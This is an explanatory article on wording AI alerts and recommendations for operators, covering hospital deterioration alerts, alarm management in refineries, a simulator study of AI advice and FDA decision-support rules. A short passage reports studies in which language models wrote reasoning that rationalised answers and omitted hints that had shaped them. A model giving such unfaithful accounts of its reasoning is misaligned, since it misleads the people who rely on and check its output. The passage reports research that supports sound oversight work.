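# Explaining AI alerts and recommendations to the people who must act on them

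## What an operator needs from an alert

A decision-support system is software that monitors a stream of data and advises a person who has to decide what to do. In a refinery, the data may be pressures and temperatures; in a cockpit, the track of another aircraft; and on a hospital ward, a patient's blood pressure and heart rate. The operator is the person who receives the output and makes the decision, such as a control-room worker, pilot, nurse or call handler. The output may be a descriptive flag, which reports a finding or risk without recommending a response, or a prescriptive recommendation, which names the action to take.

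Rules in several fields require AI systems to explain their recommendations. One version says each recommendation should state in plain language what the system detected and which options remain. This seems reasonable, but the measured effects of explanations on decisions are mixed, and the word "explanation" covers several things that serve quite different purposes for the reader.

### One alert, three wordings

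Suppose a nurse has eight patients on a surgical ward at 02:40. One of them had a bowel operation two days ago, and his blood pressure is dropping. The ward's monitoring software raises an alert. Its designers could have chosen any of these wordings:

1. "Deterioration risk: 0.82."
2. "Deterioration risk: 0.82. Systolic blood pressure down from 128 to 96 in three hours, heart rate up from 84 to 112."
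3. "Systolic blood pressure down from 128 to 96 in three hours, heart rate up from 84 to 112. At this rate, pressure reaches 85 in about an hour. Still open: repeat the reading by hand (2 minutes), call the ward doctor (usually here within 20), call the rapid response team (here within 5)."

A nurse who receives an alert may want to know what the system detected, why that counts as a warning, how likely the warning is to be right, and what she can still do about it.

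The first wording covers only the likelihood, and does so poorly. She may read 0.82 as an 82% chance that the patient is in trouble, but many scores are not probabilities. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, a study of a hospital prediction model, lists the recommended thresholds for three common scores: 60 on one scale, 5 on another and 7 on the third. The second wording adds the detected signal, meaning the change in the data that set off the alert, which she can check with a manual cuff. The third adds the remaining options and the time left but drops the score, so she can't tell how often alerts like this one are false alarms.

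None of the three covers why the pattern matters. A line explaining that might be "After bowel surgery this combination can mean bleeding or infection." A nurse from another department covering her first night on the ward might need this line, though an experienced surgical nurse hardly would.

To offer the options in the third wording, somebody has to connect the alert to the rota and the hospital's procedures, and keep that connection up to date. The prediction model uses vital signs and has no data on who is on call or how long the rapid response team takes to arrive, so even a perfect explanation of how it works wouldn't supply those options.

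### Kinds of explanation

Designers call these wordings local explanations because each concerns one patient at one moment. A global explanation describes how a system behaves in general. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends a local explanation when the user needs to understand a particular decision. It warns against giving one when the system's confidence is low, and says the interface should communicate the uncertainty instead. It also warns against giving the user too much information.

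Local explanations come in a handful of forms:

- Influential inputs: "Falling systolic pressure raised this score most, then rising heart rate."
- Highlighted image regions: a chest X-ray with a coloured patch over the lower left lung.
- Counterfactuals: "With a systolic pressure above 110, this patient would not have triggered the alert."
- Similar cases: "Of the 50 most similar past patients, 9 went to intensive care within a day."
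- Free text: "This patient may be bleeding internally, because his pressure is falling while his heart rate climbs."

These explanations give the operator different information. The similar cases give a rough idea of how likely the warning is to be right, which the list of influential inputs does not. The highlighted patch shows where to look but not what is there. The counterfactual is easy to misread because it describes what would change the software's output. A drug that raised the pressure above 110, for example, would stop the alert without stopping the bleeding.

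Free-text explanations need the most caution. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates both its answers and its explanations by producing words that are likely to come next. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to report the computation behind the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes plausible explanations, which persuade a human reader, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that led to the output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

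Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper on the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before answering, recounts one such test. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36%, yet the written reasoning never mentioned the order and instead rationalised whichever option the model had picked.

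Studies of medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran four probes on three commercial models and found that two of the models almost never acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Physicians reading the explanations saw some differences in quality between the models, while lay readers rated all three about equally good. On 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did.

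*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the pessimistic view, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others, though that finding rests on one type of hint and one set of questions. So some free-text explanations probably do report what drove the output, but the reader can't tell which ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that inspecting a text can verify the stated reasons, but finding out whether those reasons caused the answer requires intervening on the model and observing the effect.

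A nurse at 02:40 can take a blood pressure, but she isn't going to run that experiment. This seems a good reason to fill the detected-signal line directly from the monitor's data and to use generated text only to explain why the pattern matters. A clinician can judge that explanation as medicine and needn't treat it as a report on the software.

### How often the alert is right

The third wording left out the probability that a warning is right, which is usually lower than people expect. If 2% of 10,000 patients are deteriorating, and the software flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the rest, it will give 160 correct warnings and 980 false ones. About 14% of its warnings will be right.

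| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not deteriorating | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of 1,140 alerts, 160 are true. That share, 14% or about one in seven, is the positive predictive value. The other 980 are false alarms: alerts for a condition that is absent. In general, if *s* is the share of deteriorating patients the system catches (its sensitivity), *f* the share of other patients it flags, and *p* the share of patients who are deteriorating,

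positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When deterioration is rare (*p* is small), the false-alarm term dominates the denominator. Catching every deteriorating patient would raise the share of alerts that are correct only from 14% to 17%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 25%.

The 2% is realistic. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put deterioration among hospital inpatients at about 0.02 per patient-day. They calculate that at that rate, even if a score catches 99% of deteriorating patients and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, only about two in three of its alerts are correct. If it wrongly flags 4% of the others, about one in three is correct.

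Headline performance figures hide this. The invented software classifies 89.8% of patients correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly. The scoping review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* found that most studies report the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, and it takes no account of how rare deterioration is. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two sample scores. One has an area of 0.93, catches 85% of cases, and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which 11% are true. The other has an area of 0.88 and catches 70% of cases, but it produces 6 alerts a day, of which 30% are true. They consider the second more manageable. A hospital that can't accept missing the extra 15% of cases might disagree, but it would know how many more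 alerts to expect.

An alert that is right one time in seven is not necessarily bad. The literature on early warning scores has aimed for a positive predictive value between 10% and 20%, according to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, and a short bedside check is a small burden compared with a death. But the operator needs the number in a form she can use. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that even physicians confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. In its example, a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, and 1% of the population has breast cancer, so only about 7% of women who test positive have the disease. Counts are easier to handle than percentages, so "about one in seven alerts like this is real" would probably help the nurse more than "0.82".

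False alarms also complicate the case for stating the detected signal, because an alert can describe the data accurately and still be wrong about the patient. In many of the 980 false alarms, the pressure would really have fallen, because the patient was asleep or had just had a strong painkiller.

### What counts as a better decision

Testing whether an explanation improves decisions requires a way to measure decisions. In the simplest setting, the operator has two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home, and either follows or overrides the system's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. These are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, and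 a person with no time to think may follow a system she doesn't trust.

Let *a* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. Then

accuracy = *a* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice overridden).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and operators follow 80% of its right advice and override 50% of its wrong advice, their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. If adding an explanation leads them to follow 90% of the right advice but override only 40% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

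The explanation made operators more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, but no better at telling the two apart. Before, they followed 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. Afterwards they follow 90% and 60%, which is the same gap. If *a* is the share of the AI's advice that is right, accuracy changes by 0.1 × (2*a* − 1). It therefore rises when *a* is above a half, stays the same at a half and falls when *a* is lower.

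A second hypothetical explanation raises the share of correct advice that operators follow to only 85%, but it also raises the share of wrong advice that they override to 60%.

| | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 65% | 62% |
| Explanation that raises compliance | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Explanation that helps people discriminate | 80% | 72.5% | 70% |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) recommends that studies report both how much people rely on the AI and how accurate their decisions are, because either figure alone can mislead. It gives the example of two hypothetical interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One cuts how often people follow the AI from 50% to 30%, while the other raises it to 90%. An experiment run only with an 80%-accurate AI could likewise score two different explanations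 as equal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often people follow advice from whether they can tell good advice from bad.

At *a* = 0.8, operators with either explanation reach 80% accuracy, the same as the AI would reach with nobody checking it. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. With the compliance-raising explanation, out of 100 decisions, operators correctly override 8 and wrongly override another 8, so their overrides leave accuracy unchanged.

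The formula counts a person as following advice even when she would have made the same choice alone. To deal with this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record each person's answer before and after the advice appears. They can then count how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, but on a ward some errors are more serious than others.

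The ward alerts show how much that second limit matters. If each alert is read as advice to treat the patient as deteriorating, *a* is 0.14 among the alerts. That is far below a half, so the compliance-raising explanation would cut the nurses' accuracy from 54% to 47%. They would respond to 16 more patients who are deteriorating and 98 more who are not. If missing a deteriorating patient is worse than about six needless responses, the nurses would do a better job with the explanation, despite their lower accuracy. Most clinicians would surely accept that trade-off until the extra work began to take time away from other patients.

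One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. The 40 deteriorating patients in the "no alert" column could be missed this way, and changing the wording of the alert can't help them because the system doesn't issue one for them.

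*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Stating the signal behind an alert might help with the weak form if it sends the nurse to look at the patient, but it is harder to see how it would help with the strong form.

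### The conditions for acting

For an alert to help a patient, the nurse has to notice it, understand it, be able to check it, and have the time to respond, the authority to respond, and an option that works. If each of these six conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53% of alerts. An explanation mainly affects understanding and checking. If those two conditions always held and the other four stayed the same, the figure would rise to 66%. These numbers are invented and the conditions surely aren't independent, but the other four conditions still limit how much an explanation can help.

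Whether an operator notices an alert depends on how many other alerts there are. The hypothetical software, run daily, would produce about 11 alerts a day per 100 patients. Staff who get mostly false alarms stop responding, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest from experience that too few alerts also cause trouble, because staff become less familiar with how to respond.

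An alert can be easy to read and still not give an operator enough understanding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list "epistemic access" among the things a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The second wording doesn't meet this condition for anyone who doesn't already know what to do about falling pressure.

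To check an alert, an operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed the research and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. More effort spent on verification did reduce complacency, so Romeo and Conti want explanations that push people to verify for themselves. The manual reading in the third wording is meant to do this, and it works only because it takes two minutes.

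An alert can give staff time to act, but checking it also takes time. If a bedside check takes ten minutes, the 1,140 alerts take up 190 hours of nursing time, or about 71 minutes for each patient who is really deteriorating. An alert that arrives ten minutes before a cardiac arrest may be correct and well explained but of very little use. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) argue in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* for measuring how early alerts arrive and how much work they create, as well as their accuracy.

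An operator with authority and a working option has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, the ability to change the outcome. They warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. On the ward, for example, hospital policy may require the nurse to reach the doctor before she calls the rapid response team, and the doctor may be in theatre until four. Neither call would then work, but the third wording would still list both as open.

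People who have no options can also feel that they understand less. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable than participants who had a choice. So when operators complain that they didn't understand an alert, it is worth asking whether they could have done anything about it.

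## Alarm rules for chemical plants and refineries

Engineers in the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, have written detailed rules about what information an alarm must give its operator. The rules require much of what the third wording of the ward alert contained, including the actions the operator can still take and the time left to take them. They also require engineers to delete alarms that nobody can act on. An accident at a Welsh refinery shows what can go wrong when alarms lack this information and the useless ones haven't been deleted.

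### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Pembroke Cracking Company's plant at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. A cracking plant breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and summarised the failures in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

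One control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The plant and its instruments were inadequately maintained, and the plant had been modified without anyone assessing the possible consequences. During the emergency, the control panel graphics did not give the operators a proper overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

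When a shut valve stops liquid from leaving a vessel, the level rises until the liquid flows out another way. In a refinery, it often flows towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. A vessel called a knock-out drum catches the liquid before it gets there. The lessons that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws from Milford Haven include the need to fit these drums with a critical high-level alarm and to drain them fast enough that they don't overflow into the flare pipework.

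A clearly worded alarm can still mislead an operator if the data behind it is wrong. Suppose an alarm reads "Level rising, outlet valve open" when the valve is actually shut. The wording is plain and matches the data exactly, but the operator will look for the problem in the wrong place. To find the error, she needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the valve's own indicator, such as the flow in the pipe behind it, and a display that shows inflow and outflow side by side. She also needs a few quiet minutes to compare them, which she won't get while she is acknowledging one alarm after another.

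IChemE wants plants to document the operator's response to their alarms and to have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor.

### An alarm must call for a response

Three documents turn these lessons into general rules. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. IChemE (2021) points out that the guide contains no mandatory requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. EEMUA (2024) published the fourth edition in November 2024. The other two documents are standards. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that dates from 2009, and IEC 62682 is an international standard that adapted it in 2014, according to *Alarm Management Standards*, a white paper from Honeywell, which sells control systems.

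IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that indicates to the operator "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The most important part of this definition is the need for a timely response. Under what Siemens (2021) calls the cardinal rule, engineers should not configure a signal as an alarm if ignoring it would have no unacceptable consequence. EEMUA's definition, as IChemE quotes it, lacks the phrase "requiring a timely response", but IChemE also advises presenting only alarms that have a response linked to them.

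According to exida's *Alarm Management Services, Alarm Rationalization, ANSI/ISA-18.2-2009, EEMUA 191*, the rest of the alarm definition also excludes signals meant for a maintenance technician or a manager. It excludes messages that a pump has stopped or a valve has closed, too, if that is a normal condition of the process. The system can still log such events without interrupting anyone.

By this test, the ward alert "Deterioration risk: 0.82" is unfinished. Before switching it on, the hospital would have to write down what the nurse should do when she gets it.

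### Rationalizing one alarm

In a process called rationalization, engineers apply this test to every alarm in a plant. They decide whether each alarm is justified, then record its basis and settings. According to exida, the basis consists of the cause, the consequence, the corrective action and the time to respond, and the settings are the priority and the setpoint, which is the reading at which the alarm goes off. The International Society of Automation, which publishes ISA-18.2, has published a separate technical report on rationalization, *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016).

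*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Nitrogen maintains the pressure in the methanol tank. If the pressure drops too far, air gets in, and air mixed with methanol vapour can burn. The example below takes its faults, actions and pressure limits from the simulator, but its response time, priority and setpoint are invented.

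| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Low pressure in methanol tank |
| Cause | Automatic nitrogen control has failed, or the nitrogen supply has failed |
| Consequence | Below 0.98, air contaminates the tank; at 0.97, the plant shuts down; at worst, the tank implodes |
| Corrective action | Switch the nitrogen valve to manual and adjust it. If no nitrogen flows, switch to the backup supply and slow the methanol pump |
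| Time to respond | 7 minutes |
| Priority | High |
| Setpoint | 0.987 |

The setpoint follows from the time to respond. Say the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out which fault it is and one to act, and the nitrogen then takes two minutes to have an effect. If the pressure falls by 0.001 a minute, then

setpoint = limit + rate of fall × time needed = 0.98 + 0.001 × 7 = 0.987.

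If the pressure falls three times as fast, the calculated setpoint is 1.001. The alarm would then always be on in a tank that normally runs at 1.00. No setpoint can give the operator seven minutes in that case, so the engineers have to automate the response or change the plant. Smaller versions of this conflict are common, because moving a setpoint closer to normal conditions gives the operator more time but causes more false alarms.

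People wrote the remaining options in this record in advance, when they had time to argue about them and others could check them. They don't come from software interpreting the plant at the moment of the fault. The two standards also endorse showing the operator this material as an alarm response procedure, which exida says some plants call "Alarm Help". The alarm itself then only has to show which reading crossed its limit and how fast it is changing.

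If the team can't fill in the corrective action for an alarm, the alarm must be removed. For example, a second alarm on the same tank might sound at 0.97, when the automatic shutdown has already started. If the operator has nothing left to do about the pressure, a log entry would serve as well. If she still has something to do, such as confirming that the pumps stopped, the team should record that as the corrective action and can keep the alarm.

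### The work in an alarm flood

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. According to Honeywell, the three documents set similar performance measures for alarm systems. The alarm rate needs a limit because operators need time to respond. If each alarm takes two minutes to read, check and act on, an operator working through them one at a time can handle at most 30 an hour.

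| Alarms in 10 minutes | Work they create | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 20% |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 30 | 60 minutes | 600% |

An operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes has most of her time left for watching the process, but five alarms in ten minutes take up all of it. In the flood of 30, she has dealt with only five after ten minutes, and the one that mattered may well be among the 25 still waiting. Rewriting all 30 in clearer language might cut the time for each from two minutes to one and a half, but she would still need 45 minutes to deal with them all.

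Priorities are supposed to solve this, but they work only if few alarms have the top one. In a student dissertation, Guy compared a company's alarm data with the three documents and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard percentage limit. If a plant means one alarm in 20 to be high priority, a flood of 30 should contain one or two of them, which take about three minutes to handle. At five to six times that share, it contains eight or nine, which take 15 to 18 minutes. Each engineer who marked an alarm as urgent may have had a decent reason, but the operator has to handle all of their urgent alarms together.

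### Testing the alarms and the AI on a simulated plant

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and split them into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had the same, plus prioritised alarms with the non-critical ones filtered out. The third had prioritised alarms and read the procedures on a screen, and the fourth had everything the third had plus AI advice. The analysis covers 87 participants.

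Each participant faced three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and in another, the main nitrogen supply failed. In the hardest, temperature control failed in the heat recovery section, which set off an alarm flood and could have overheated the reactor. The participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes.

Prioritised alarms made little difference in the two tank faults. In the flood, the group that had them made significantly fewer errors than the group without (p = 0.034; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred) and held off the temperature spike for longer. The comparison involved 31 statistical tests, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. Seven did, which suggests a real effect, though the result for errors is among the weaker ones. The study reports that the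 group without prioritised alarms did better on one measure, how close participants' settings came to those in the procedure.

Moving the procedures from paper to a screen sped up the response to the simplest of the three faults but had no significant effect on errors in any of them.

The AI advice comes closest to what rules on explanation require. The AI detected the fault early, described the potential consequences and gave a shortened procedure adapted to the current state of the plant. In both tank faults, participants with the advice reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms to deal with than participants with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the nitrogen failure, their settings were also more accurate. The advice did not lower error rates, but nearly everyone recovered from the easiest fault with or without it. In the alarm flood, the AI group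 acknowledged more alarms, and no other measure differed significantly.

The researchers estimated each group's chance of success by fitting two statistical models to the same data. For the alarm flood, the two models gave different results for which set-up was best.

| Set-up | Success in the flood, Bayesian network | Success in the flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
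| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same plus AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression seems less informative than the Bayesian network, which models how the variables depend on one another. The regression has a single coefficient for the group, so it treats the four set-ups as an ordered scale and can hardly detect that the second was the best. The Bayesian network has no such restriction, but its groups have only about 21 people each, so the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to one person. The safest reading is that prioritising helped in the flood, and that the experiment can't show whether the AI advice helped or hurt.

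The number of alarms was the best predictor of error in the Bayesian network. In the flood, an "error" means that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm, so losing control adds alarms by definition, and the correlation does not show that more alarms cause more errors. Reaction time did not predict errors in either model, which makes the AI's clearest benefit, faster reactions, somewhat less valuable.

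### How the AI chose its advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe the system behind the advice. One part is an influence diagram, a model that experts built from the physical equations of the plant. It estimates how probable each fault is, given the readings, and then picks the action with the highest expected value:

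EU(*a*) = sum over all faults *h* of *U*(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings),

where *U*(*a*, *h*) is the value of taking action *a* when the fault is *h*.

In the tank alarm example, with invented values, the diagram gives an 80% chance that automatic control has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed. Opening the valve by hand is worth 100 if control has failed and nothing if the nitrogen supply has failed. Switching to the backup supply is worth 60 and 90 respectively. The expected values are 80 for the valve and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 for the backup, so the advice is to open the valve. If the chance of a control failure drops below about 69%, the advice changes to switching to the backup supply. An operator who reads only "open the nitrogen valve" can't tell whether a control failure was nearly certain or only just likely enough to justify that advice. In the second case,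 she should look at the nitrogen flow first.

The other part of the system is a reinforcement learning model, which learned by trial and error on the simulator and proposes an exact setting for a control. Its reasoning is opaque, so the designers made the panel display the exact setting only when it falls inside the influence diagram's range. Otherwise the operator sees the range and the procedure. This check is sensible because it limits the harm from a strange suggestion without asking the operator to judge it.

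Abbas and colleagues compared participants with and without the AI panel. Their set-ups match those of the last two groups above, and the experiment belongs to the same research project. Many of the sessions are probably the same, so the results don't count as a replication. They report 47 participants, although their two group sizes add up to 48. Averaged over the faults, the AI group was faster and reported a lower workload, but recovered the plant about as often as the group without the panel. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked at the AI's suggestions more than at the full procedures.

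They also scored lower on questionnaires about situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them. (The paper's abstract reports an increase, but the comparison between the groups showed the opposite.) This difference may matter more than the time saved. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers to their regression, one self-rating of situational awareness became a strong predictor of success, while training and familiarity with the plant dropped out of the model. Participants who had just overheated a reactor may have rated their own awareness lower because of it. Still, a panel that gives people the next step could plausibly lead them to stop following what the plant is doing, which would do the most damage when that step is wrong.

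In the flood scenario, the operator also couldn't repair the fault from the control room. As Abbas and colleagues describe it, the operator adjusts the cooling water, finds that this doesn't work and calls the supervisor, who says that a field operator has to fix the problem on site. Until then the control room can only keep the reactor's temperature down. A correct diagnosis is of limited use to someone who can't carry out the repair, but knowing which of the many alarms concern the reactor helps immediately. That would explain why filtering helped in the flood and the advice did not, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

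### From students to working plants

Students on a simulator may well behave differently from people who have run the same plant for 20 years. Experienced operators know many of the procedures by heart, so a shortened version should save them less time. They may also be quicker to notice when the advice makes no sense.

Other simulator work has similar limits. Abbas and colleagues describe a study in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. These results are more favorable to decision support than the formaldehyde results, but such software should do best at picking the right procedure from a set that contains it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic study, which sought participants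 with substantial expertise and tested them in a replica of an electricity control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Pandemic restrictions meant testing one person at a time, however, so the study can't show what happens when operators working together disagree about whether to trust the software.

Plant data could show whether rationalization helps in practice if someone compared how operators handled similar upsets before and after the change. Serious upsets are rare at any one plant, so this could take years. Snelgar, in another student dissertation, studied how to introduce ISA-18.2 at a large coal-fired power plant that had never managed its alarms, but the outcome of interest was the alarm system's performance. A plant can improve that quickly by deleting half its alarms, whether or not its operators then make better decisions. For now,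 the case for rationalization relies heavily on accidents like Milford Haven, calculations like those above and one moderately convincing simulator result.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

Critics can object that this preparation fails when operators need it most, because a rationalization team records only the causes it can think of. At Milford Haven, a valve indicator was wrong and the plant contained a modification that nobody had assessed. A team that had imagined this combination would presumably have fixed it. If a fault is not in the records, the prepared response may be useless or even harmful, and operators used to following prepared responses may persist with it.

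The objection applies more strongly to the AI advice. In an influence diagram, the probabilities of the possible faults add up to 100%. If the experts left out a fault, the diagram still divides the full 100% among the faults they included. The system can then give confident advice about a problem the plant doesn't have. The experts could add an "unknown fault" to the list, but they would have to decide what the system should advise in that case.

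Defenders of rationalization reply that it frees the operator's attention for unforeseen faults. If she can handle nine routine alarms from their records, and 20 pointless ones never sound, she has time to work on the tenth. The formaldehyde experiment gives this some support, since filtering helped in the alarm flood. But the researchers had designed that fault and written a procedure for it, so it wasn't unforeseen. A fair test would use a fault missing from both the procedures and the AI's model, and would compare operators with and without each kind of support. I expect filtering would do better than advice in that test.

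Here too, deleting an alarm that has no response of its own can remove a clue to a fault that nobody expected. Keeping the reading on a display or in the log, where an operator can look it up, partly solves this problem. This works only if the displays are good, and the panels at Milford Haven gave no proper overview. The rules also leave some room for alarms without a known cause. IChemE's list of conditions that justify an alarm includes an abnormal condition that requires "assessment and response", so "find out why these two flows disagree" can count as a corrective action.

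Shutting the unit down is useful even when nobody understands the fault, and according to HSE it is what should have happened at Milford Haven. An alarm record can state in advance when to do this, for example "if the level is still rising after ten minutes, shut down, whatever the valve indicator shows". The operator also needs the authority to stop production on her own judgement, and managers who will back her when the fault turns out to have been a broken sensor.

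## What law and regulators require a recommendation to explain

Alarm rules in chemical plants require engineers to write down how the operator should respond to an alarm before they switch it on. Laws on medical software and AI aim instead to prevent people from following a machine whose reasoning they can't check. They therefore deal mostly with where a recommendation came from, with little detail on what the operator can still do.

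One hospital alert can show how the laws differ. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Suppose a nurse on a night shift gets this message:

"The patient may have sepsis. Their temperature is 38.9°C. Since 22:00, their heart rate has risen from 88 to 118 and their breathing rate from 16 to 26. The options are to repeat the readings, take blood cultures, or call the doctor about antibiotics."

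The message gives the detected signal and some remaining options. Neither American nor EU law requires exactly this information, and in the United States even a perfect explanation would not exempt the software's maker from regulation.

### Explaining as a way out of device regulation

American law treats much medical software as a medical device, like a pacemaker or an infusion pump. The maker of a device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The test for which software is excluded is now in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*.

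The FDA divides the test into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to escape:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from sensors that measure the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
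4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

So the law doesn't require companies to explain their recommendations. A company avoids device regulation if it explains them well enough and meets the other criteria. If it prefers to keep its methods secret, it can still sell the software, but it has to satisfy the FDA first.

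The fourth criterion also concerns the software's intended use. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons doesn't turn the software into a device, as long as the maker intended her to be able to check those reasons and gave her the means to do so. This makes the rule workable, because a company can't control how its customers use its product. It also means that software can meet the criterion without anyone showing that doctors review its advice.

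Congress allowed the health secretary to revoke a piece of software's exemption from device regulation after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. The secretary must also consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

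### What the FDA counts as enough

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on how the agency reads these criteria. It isn't binding, and companies may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they provide four things:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them and why they are relevant;
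- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three can go in the labelling, which a nurse might read once during training. Only the last has to come with the output, and it is the closest the FDA comes to asking for the detected signal. The agency adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

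In one FDA example that meets the fourth criterion, software uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest scan. It also displays the patient's average step count next to those of similar patients, along with limitations such as days with no step count.

In the second example, software reads a patient's records after her annual mammogram and also lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the professionals have the time and training to assess the studies behind it. The software still fails because the company hasn't adequately disclosed which information it takes from the records. The company also hasn't given details of the training and validation data, such as breast density and ethnicity, so a doctor can't judge whether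 the results apply to her patients. Nor has it disclosed the key variables behind each recommendation.

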